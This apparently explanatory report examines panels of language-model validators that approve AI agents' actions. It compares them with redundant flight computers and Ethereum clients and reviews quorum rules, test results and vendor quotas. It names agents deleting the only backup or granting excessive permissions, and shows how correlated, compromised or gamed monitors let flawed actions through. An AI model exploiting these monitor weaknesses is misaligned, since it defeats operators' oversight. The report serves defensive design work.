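Each Airbus has a primary and a secondary control system. Both use paired computers, where one issues commands and the other calculates the same commands separately. If their results differ too much, the pair disconnects and another pair takes over. On the A320, separate teams wrote the four programs, one for each computer in a primary and a secondary pair, in a mixture of Pascal, C and assembly language. The secondary system can fly the aircraft with simpler control rules, so a mistake in the more elaborate rules need not affect both systems.

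The monitoring computer resembles a validator that has a veto and works out its own answer before comparing it with the builder's. But the two computers calculate their numbers from much the same sensor readings, so a disagreement usually means that one of them is faulty. A language-model validator often judges actions that have no single correct answer.

Boeing's 777 has three identical flight computers, each with three processors, made by AMD, Motorola and Intel. Boeing originally planned to have separate teams write different software for the three processors, but dropped the plan for three reasons. Managing several teams would be difficult and prone to error. Keeping the teams apart would stop engineers from talking to one another and correcting mistakes in the requirements. Boeing also doubted that separately written programs would avoid shared programming errors, and Knight and Leveson's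 experiment had suggested that they would not.

Instead, one team wrote a single program in the language Ada, and Boeing used formal methods to check the program's algorithms. Three different compilers translated the program for the three types of processor. A fault in one compiler or processor type should therefore affect only one of the three processors in each computer, but a mistake in the source code could affect all nine processors.

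The Airbus suppliers also became less independent over time. Thomson-CSF built the A320's primary computers, and SFENA helped build the secondary ones. Their avionics businesses later merged into Sextant Avionique, which is now part of Thales. For the A380, Thales supplied the primary computers and Diehl Aerospace, a joint venture between Thales and the Diehl Group, supplied the secondary ones. Different processors, different programming languages and separate management kept the two systems diverse. Airbus could arrange this because it commissioned the computers, whereas an operator that buys access to two finished language models can't require their developers to use different training data.

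The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies that aircraft are safe to fly. Industry guidance encourages dissimilar designs but allows credit only for the types of error that the differences have been shown to cover. Regulators certified both the Airbus design, which used separate software teams, and the Boeing design, which used a single team.

Flight experience can't show whether either design meets the usual target of less than one failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 4,000 hours a year, would need 750 years to fly that many. Certification therefore has to rely mostly on analysis and on how engineers developed the system.

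Space missions provide more direct evidence. In April 2001, all three of the main control computers on the International Space Station failed a few days after engineers installed new software. The computers one level below had a different job and ran different programs. They kept life support running, switched to a reduced mode and sent the failed computers a restart command. One of the three came back online. All these computers used the same type of Intel processor and the same programming language, so the difference in function seems to be why the lower-level computers kept working.

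The NRC left out aircraft and spacecraft when it calculated its weights because limits on size and weight restricted their options, and because their designers relied more on mature development processes than on diversity. AI validators have no limits on physical weight, but outsiders know much less about how developers made them.

### Ethereum

Ethereum's "validators" are participants in a blockchain network who each deposit its currency, ether, and vote on which transactions to add to a shared record. To avoid confusion with AI validators, the rest of this section calls them participants.

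Participants run two programs, a consensus client that handles the voting and an execution client that processes the transactions. Separate teams write competing clients in different programming languages to a common specification. Once participants with two-thirds of the deposits have voted for a set of transactions, it becomes final, meaning that nobody can normally reverse it.

This rule makes popular clients dangerous. If more than a third of participants use one client and a bug stops it, the others can't reach two-thirds, so new transactions remain reversible. If more than two-thirds use it, a bug could make an invalid version of the record final. Participants who voted for that version could not easily return to the correct one, because the network punishes contradictory votes. According to *Client diversity*, a guide on Ethereum's website, each could lose the full standard deposit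 of 32 ether. A panel of AI validators faces a similar danger when several of them use the same model.

The guide's latest figures date from October 2025. Among consensus clients, Lighthouse had 42.7% of the market, Prysm 30.9%, Teku 13.9% and Nimbus 8.7%. Among execution clients, Geth had 41%, Nethermind 38% and Besu 16%. No client had two-thirds of its market, but Lighthouse, Geth and Nethermind each had more than one-third. A bug shared by Lighthouse and Prysm would have affected almost 74% of participants.

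A serious bug hit Prysm on 4 December 2025, just after a network upgrade. *Post Fusaka issues summary* explains that out-of-date votes made Prysm reconstruct earlier states of the record. This used up the computers' resources and stopped almost all Prysm clients from responding in time. Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems* lists 248 missing blocks out of 1,344 (18.5%) over about four and a half hours, and participation as low as 75%.

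But Data Always (2025) reported in *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* that the network never stopped finalizing transactions. Because Prysm's share was below a third, the other clients could still supply the necessary votes. If a similar bug had stopped every Lighthouse client, only about 57% of participants would have remained, too few for finality.

Ethereum lost finality in May 2023, when 37.6% of participants used Prysm. Blockworks' *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU* describes nine voting periods, nearly an hour, without it. Participation fell to 30.7%. Even if every Prysm user had dropped out, 62.4% would have remained, so the problem must also have affected users of other clients. Limiting each client's share is therefore not enough if several clients can have problems at the same time.

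Having different clients helped Ethereum withstand an attack in 2016. The attackers made Geth, then the dominant client, carry out a slow disk operation tens of thousands of times per block. Other clients didn't have this weakness and kept the network running while Geth's developers fixed it.

Ethereum's rewards and penalties encourage participants to spread themselves across clients, as eth2book.info's *Part 2* explains, but no authority forces them to. For example, the penalty for contradictory votes rises with the number of participants who commit the offence together, so using a popular client carries extra risk. Yet three clients each had more than a third of their market in October 2025, which suggests that these incentives are too weak to enforce the limit.

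Ethereum's measure also depends on knowing who uses which client. Researchers have to estimate the shares of consensus clients with an algorithm that looks for traces each client leaves, and the algorithm sometimes confuses the smaller clients. A client's name does at least identify a known program, whereas an AI product's brand may not show whose model it uses.

The Prysm failure was also easy to notice because blocks and votes went missing, but when AI validators all miss the same error, the result looks like a successful check.

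## Proposed rules for selecting and maintaining a diverse ensemble

Ethereum can only encourage its participants to use different clients, but an operator of AI validators chooses which of them vote on each action and can refuse the action if no suitable panel is available. *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, in which He and Yu describe the deletion of the backups, proposes a fixed procedure for making these decisions.

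### Selecting a panel by rule

The procedure starts with a registry of validators. Each entry lists the validator's model family, its role, the system data it may read, and a weight based on its past reliability in a field such as databases or access control.

When an agent proposes an action, the system gives it a risk score between 0 and 1. The base score is the largest of three numbers: how hard the action is to undo, how sensitive the data is, and the share of the system affected multiplied by the privilege needed. An irreversible deletion therefore scores high even if it touches only one directory. Missing or outdated evidence raises the score. Without its scaling factors, the formula is

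risk = 1 − (1 − base score) × (1 − uncertainty)

so a base score of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.5 give a risk of 0.7.

Riskier actions need a larger panel, more approval and less correlation between members. The system fills the panel one seat at a time, ranking candidates by weight, then by how much diversity they would add, then by whether they fill a role the panel still needs. It takes the highest-ranked candidate that keeps the error correlation of every pair below the limit and keeps the panel within its caps on members from one model family or with one role. If it can't complete a panel, it rejects the action or escalates it.

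Each member then votes separately. The system assigns each vote a confidence based mainly on the member's record, then multiplies each approving member's weight by its confidence and adds the results. The action passes if the total reaches the threshold and no member in a critical role has rejected it with high confidence. A separate gate repeats the selection and checks the signatures before carrying out the action, so a compromised coordinator can't substitute a more lenient panel.

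Filling seats one at a time can fail even when a qualifying panel exists. Suppose a panel needs three of the validators A, B, C and D, and no pair may have a correlation above 0.4. A ranks highest, but its correlation with both B and C is 0.5. All other pairs are below the limit. The procedure picks A, then D, and then has no eligible third member, although B, C and D would qualify. An operator with a small registry could avoid this by checking every combination. With 24 validators, there are only 346,104 possible panels of seven.

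The limit on correlation can also exclude the safer pair of validators. In an earlier example, two strong validators with a phi of 0.6 jointly missed far fewer flawed items than two weaker ones with a phi of 0.3. A limit of 0.5 would allow only the weaker pair. Ranking candidates by reliability reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the limit applies no matter how reliable the candidates are.

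### The test on 500 scenarios

He and Yu tested the method on 500 synthetic scenarios about databases, access permissions and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. They used 100 scenarios to set the weights and estimate correlations, and the other 400 for the test. The main results leave out 30 test scenarios that lacked the evidence needed for a clear answer. The remaining 250 safe actions and 120 unsafe ones each went through five runs.

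| Method | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Static rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The agent reviews its own action | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Panel from a single model family | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full method | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Full method without diversity | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Full method without vetoes | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| Full method without confidence weights | 2.1% | 5.8% |
| Full method with generic roles | 14.8% | 15.1% |

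The full method approved about two of the 600 unsafe trials. Vetoes were clearly worth having in this test, since removing them let through about 20 more unsafe trials and only about six more safe ones.

The gap between 21.0% and 0.3% in the comparison with a single-family panel combines the effect of mixing models with the effect of using better ones. Every seat on that panel went to the same compact model, whereas the full method could also use two frontier models from different providers and a model specialised in code. A fairer test would have included a panel using only the best frontier model, with the same roles and vetoes.

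He and Yu's simulation gives some idea of how much the better models and the voting rules contributed. They resampled the validators' verdicts at different levels of error correlation. The full method's unsafe approvals rose from 0.1% with no correlation to 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5, and to 8.4% at full correlation, compared with 21.0% for the single-family panel at full correlation. Mixing models can't help at full correlation, because the errors already coincide as much as the validators' individual error rates allow, yet the full method still did far better. More than half of the gap in the main test may therefore come from more accurate validators, vetoes and weights.

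The roles also seem to have made the validators more accurate. With generic roles, the panel made more errors of both kinds, which is hard to explain by correlation alone. But rewording the prompt changed little in the judge experiments described earlier. One likely reason is that the roles here matched the hazards. The unsafe scenarios included deleting the only working backup and granting excessive permissions, and the panel could include a backup reviewer and an access-control reviewer. Real agents will also make mistakes that no role was written to catch.

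Roles also had to provide much of the variety on the largest panels, because these had seven seats but only four model classes to draw from, so at least three seats repeated a class. Only 89 of the 400 test actions had a seven-seat panel, while 164 had a panel of two.

He and Yu wrote the scenarios from 12 families of template, and the labels follow rules that they also wrote and checked. The 120 unsafe scenarios are therefore less varied than 120 real incidents would be. Even if the scenarios had been fully independent and the panel had caught every one, the result would show only that the miss rate was probably below about 2.5%. The correlation estimates are based on even less evidence. They are calculated separately for each field, but the calibration set had only 30 unsafe scenarios, an average of ten per field, so a validator with a 10% miss rate would miss only about one in each field.

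The figure for static rules is also puzzling. A rule engine should give the same verdict every time it sees the same action, so the number of unsafe scenarios it misses should be a whole number, but 34.7% of 120 is 41.6. Either something else varied between runs or the figure is slightly wrong.

The method was at least fast and cheap. Checking a low-risk action took a median of 1.45 seconds and cost about half a cent on average, while checking a high-risk one took a median of 4.12 seconds and cost about eight cents on average.

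### Counting how many validators can be wrong together

He and Yu's *The Honest Quorum Problem* uses the two limits described earlier rather than a limit on pairwise correlation, which doesn't control how many validators approve the same flawed action. One limit is on mistaken approvals of a flawed action, and the other is on missing approvals of a sound one. A different vendor, model or prompt counts in a panel's favor only if tests show that it lowers one of these limits.

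Suppose a panel has N validators, an attacker may control up to f of them, and the limits for the rest are e mistaken approvals and u missing ones. The number of approvals needed, q, then has to meet three conditions:

q > f + e

q > (N + f)/2

q ≤ N − f − u

The first condition stops a flawed action from collecting enough approvals, and the third ensures that a sound one can. The second prevents two contradictory approvals for the same decision. Any two groups of q validators share at least 2q − N members. If that number is greater than f, at least one shared member is outside the attacker's control and never signs both approvals. A system with a single gate that decides each proposal only once may not need the second condition.

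He and Yu apply the conditions to two hypothetical panels of seven validators, assuming that an attacker may control one validator in each. The first panel consists of seven copies of one model. They assume that up to five copies approve the same flawed action and up to two fail to support a sound one. The first condition then requires seven approvals, but only 7 − 1 − 2 = 4 are guaranteed for a sound action, so no threshold works.

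The second panel uses three model families, with varied prompts and sources. He and Yu assume that at most two validators approve the same flawed action and at most one fails to support a sound one. The first condition requires at least four approvals, the second requires at least five, and the third allows no more than five, so the panel meets all three conditions only with a threshold of five.

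The assumption of two wrong approvals looks optimistic, because with seven seats and three families, at least one family must have three seats. If all three approved the same flawed action, a threshold of five would still block it, since an attacker's vote would bring the total only to four. The panel has less room for error on sound actions. If two validators besides the attacker's failed to approve a sound action, rather than the one assumed, the operator could count on only four approvals, too few for the panel to work.

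The example also accepts a high level of risk, since up to 5% of flawed actions may still get enough approvals. An operator could choose a stricter target for deleting backups, but would need many more test items. He and Yu warn that a few hundred examples can't support a claim of a failure rate of one in a million.

### When test results expire

The estimates apply only to the panel and the kind of work on which the operator measured them, so the scheme by He and Yu records them in a signed risk profile. The profile also specifies the approved kinds of action, the exact model versions, prompts and tools, and the amount of evidence the validators may share. Before each vote, the system checks that the action and the panel still match the profile, and escalates the action if they don't.

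A profile typically expires after 30 days, and renewing it requires a new test on fresh items. The operator must withdraw it early if a validator's model, software, tools or document sources change, if the validator becomes too slow or can no longer do the work, or if an outside audit finds an unsafe approval.

The 30-day period is a rule of thumb, and model changes could easily make earlier tests necessary. Suppose each of seven models changes once every 90 days, at different times. On average, one of them changes about every 13 days, so few profiles would last the full 30 days.

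Running the models is a small part of the cost of testing. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* reports a cost of eight cents per seven-member check, so a test on 1,000 items would cost about $80. Writing and labelling 1,000 new items every month is likely to cost far more, especially if an expert has to decide whether each action was safe.

He and Yu suggest a higher threshold or human review while a profile is out of date. For seven validators, one of which an attacker might control, the higher threshold is six approvals, which protects against up to four mistaken approvals from the other validators. But the mixed panel in the example can count on only five approvals for a sound action, so some legitimate work would stop until the new test was finished.

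### Labels or measurements

An operator could enforce diversity more simply with quotas, such as at most two validators from one vendor, at most two descended from one base model, and at least one rule-based validator. Like the scoring method for nuclear control systems, quotas need no failure data. Their value depends on how well vendor, base model and validator type predict joint failure.

The evidence on vendor labels is mixed. In Kohli's panel, judges from the same developer were only slightly more correlated than the rest. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, found a larger difference among 12 models that answered medical questions, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. These are correlations between hidden scores, so they can't be compared directly with Kohli's. Several of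 the same-family pairs were closely related models, such as GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions. Ghanem predicts that vendor names will be a weaker guide to joint failure than measured overlap in data, lineage and training, but no study has yet tested this directly.

Turkmen and colleagues also tested selecting models by measurement. They turned the medical questions into 8,366 true-or-false items and used 80% of them to estimate how the models' answers were related. Their method picks the most informative model first, then repeatedly adds the one that gives the most new information about the right answer. The five models it chose had a combined error rate of 16.3% on the remaining items, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models and about 16.9% for the most accurate model alone.

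That is a small gain for a lot of measurement, and the models were answering questions rather than judging actions. Selecting for diversity can also go wrong. In the same experiment, a rival method penalised models for giving similar answers but ignored how their errors were related. It chose several weak models, including two that were right only about two-thirds of the time, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

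Labels and measurements can also be gamed in different ways. A vendor can get around a quota by selling another company's model under its own name. A probe set becomes less useful once a vendor trains on it or an attacker learns its contents, so Ghanem advises operators to keep probe sets secret and rotate them. Keeping them secret is hard with closed models because the operator has to send every item to the vendor.

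Limiting each vendor's seats may protect better against very rare failures than measuring how often models fail together. Suppose a faulty update makes all of one vendor's models approve everything. Earlier tests would not have shown this correlation, but a cap of two seats would limit the damage to two votes. Measurement is better at finding unexpected overlap, such as two models from rival vendors that miss the same flaws, and at detecting gradual changes in a model's mistakes, which a vendor cap can't detect. An operator could sensibly cap each vendor's seats below the number of approvals needed, then test the panels the cap allows.

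A third approach is to map what the validators depend on. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, count the smallest number of separate faults that could reach enough validators to approve an action. If approval requires three of five validators, and three of the five read the same monitoring data, one fault in that data could be enough. Adding two more validators doesn't help if the threshold stays at three, because the same three can still approve the action. The operator would have to raise the threshold or give some validators different data.

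This count needs no failure statistics, but it includes only listed dependencies, and discovering another may lower the count but cannot raise it. It is also conservative, since a validator that reads faulty data may still reject the action. So far, only proofs and simulations support the method. He and Yu have prepared a benchmark of 120 tasks that others can use to test it on real models.

### Three vendors and seven seats

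Suppose an operator wants seven language-model validators but finds only three vendors whose models are good enough. The most even split is three validators from vendor A and two each from B and C. In the worst case, models from the same vendor always return the same verdict. Suppose also that models from different vendors err independently, and that each model misses 10% of flawed actions and raises false alarms on 5% of sound ones.

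| Approvals needed | Who has to approve | Flawed actions missed | Sound actions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Any two vendors | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Five | A and at least one other | 1.9% | 5.2% |
| Six or seven | All three vendors | 0.1% | 14.3% |

These are the same results that three validators would give under a majority vote, a majority vote where one validator has a veto, and a unanimous vote. The four extra seats only add cost. With a threshold of five, they also give vendor A a veto that the operator may not have intended. If A goes offline, only four votes remain, so all work stops.

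In practice, models from one vendor don't make exactly the same errors, so the extra validators have some value. With Kohli's correlations of 0.44 within a developer and 0.39 between developers, the seven validators are worth 2.05 independent votes, compared with 1.69 for one validator from each of the three vendors. Adding a rule-based validator that has a correlation of 0.05 with each of those three raises the figure to 2.41. Four validators can therefore be worth more than seven if the rules cover enough of the flaws that matter.

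A cap of two seats per vendor would leave the seventh seat empty. The operator then has several options.

The operator could reduce the panel to six validators, two from each vendor. With the limits from He and Yu's mixed panel (one validator under an attacker's control, two mistaken approvals and one missing approval), six validators work with a threshold of four approvals. Five would not, because they would also need four approvals but could count on only three. Five would be enough if the operator could rule out an attacker controlling any of them.

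Experiments support smaller panels, though not for approving agents' actions. Groups of five from Kohli's nine judges were worth 1.96 independent votes on average, about 90% of the full panel's worth. In a second experiment by Turkmen and colleagues, on general-knowledge questions, all 13 models together had an error rate of about 17.1%, compared with 15.0% for the best model alone. This is partly because their method learns what each pattern of answers means, and 13 models can produce 8,192 patterns, many of which were rare or absent in the data.

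**Another type of validator** is the option with the most direct evidence from agent actions. In the comparison described earlier, three Anthropic judges missed some harmful actions, and a set of rules caught more of these than a fourth language model did. He and Yu also recommend static rules as a first line of defence, but they tested the rules only in isolation, so their results can't show how many of the panel's misses the rules would have caught.

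**Separate evidence.** The operator could keep the same models but give each one different records to check. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* tested this on payments. A rule requiring approvals based on at least two separate sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4%. The two rules were equally safe on the test data. In the backup example, one validator could read the storage system's list of restore points and another could examine the directory itself. This works only where separate records exist.

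**A specially trained model.** An operator could fine-tune a validator on flawed actions that the rest of the panel misses, then test it on fresh items to see whether it fails on different items from the rest of the panel. None of the experiments described here tested this. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their maths checker to be more accurate, not to make different mistakes from its partners. The new validator would also still be built on a base model, possibly one already on the panel.

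**Human review.** He and Yu assumed a median human response time of 12 minutes for comparison, but did not test human reviewers. Ghanem sets out ways to check whether a review is real, such as comparing the time reviewers take with the time they have to decide. A reviewer who never overrules a model known to make mistakes probably isn't checking its work. Ghanem also expects that, when there are many actions, auditing a sample would catch more errors than asking people to approve every one. This is still a hypothesis, and sampling suits only actions that can be undone.

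**Refusal.** *Semantic Quorum Assurance* rejects or escalates an action if it can't form a panel, but the test doesn't seem to have used this step, since the reported panel sizes account for all 400 actions. Nobody therefore knows how often a real operator with strict limits would be left without a panel. Frequent refusals would pressure staff to use the emergency override, which He and Yu consider necessary. They want overrides to require strong authentication, be limited in number, and leave a record for later review.

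Refusal makes the most sense when an action is irreversible and can wait. Deleting old backups, for example, can nearly always wait. If an irreversible action can't wait for a person, Ghanem says the agent should not be able to take it at all.

### What buyers can ask vendors for

Much of this depends on information that vendors control. He and Yu propose contracts that fix the model version. Without such a contract, they would treat any unannounced update as a reason to distrust the old test results. Vendors withdraw old versions, so the operator would also need enough notice to test a replacement. An open-weight model on the operator's own machines avoids the problem because it changes only when the operator changes it.

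Ghanem suggests that vendors disclose how far their training data overlaps, but doesn't set out a procedure. No vendor can measure this overlap alone, because it would need to know what its rivals used. An outside body could compare vendors' confidential lists of sources and report only the amount of overlap. A buyer could also ask which base model and teacher models a product descends from, and use provenance tests to check some of the answers.

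Buyers also need contract terms that protect their probe sets. These could forbid the vendor from keeping the test items or training on them, although a breach would be hard to prove. The same terms matter in normal use, because validators often receive system logs and security settings. He and Yu's prototype removes passwords, internal addresses and similar details before sending anything to an outside model, and they note that some operators may have to use private or local models instead.

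Buyers could help one another by publishing the correlations they measure, with the names and versions of the models. The test report by He and Yu identifies its four models only by type, such as "compact", and the exact names are in separate records that they plan to release. Without those names, a reader can't tell whether the compact model came from the same developer as one of the frontier models.
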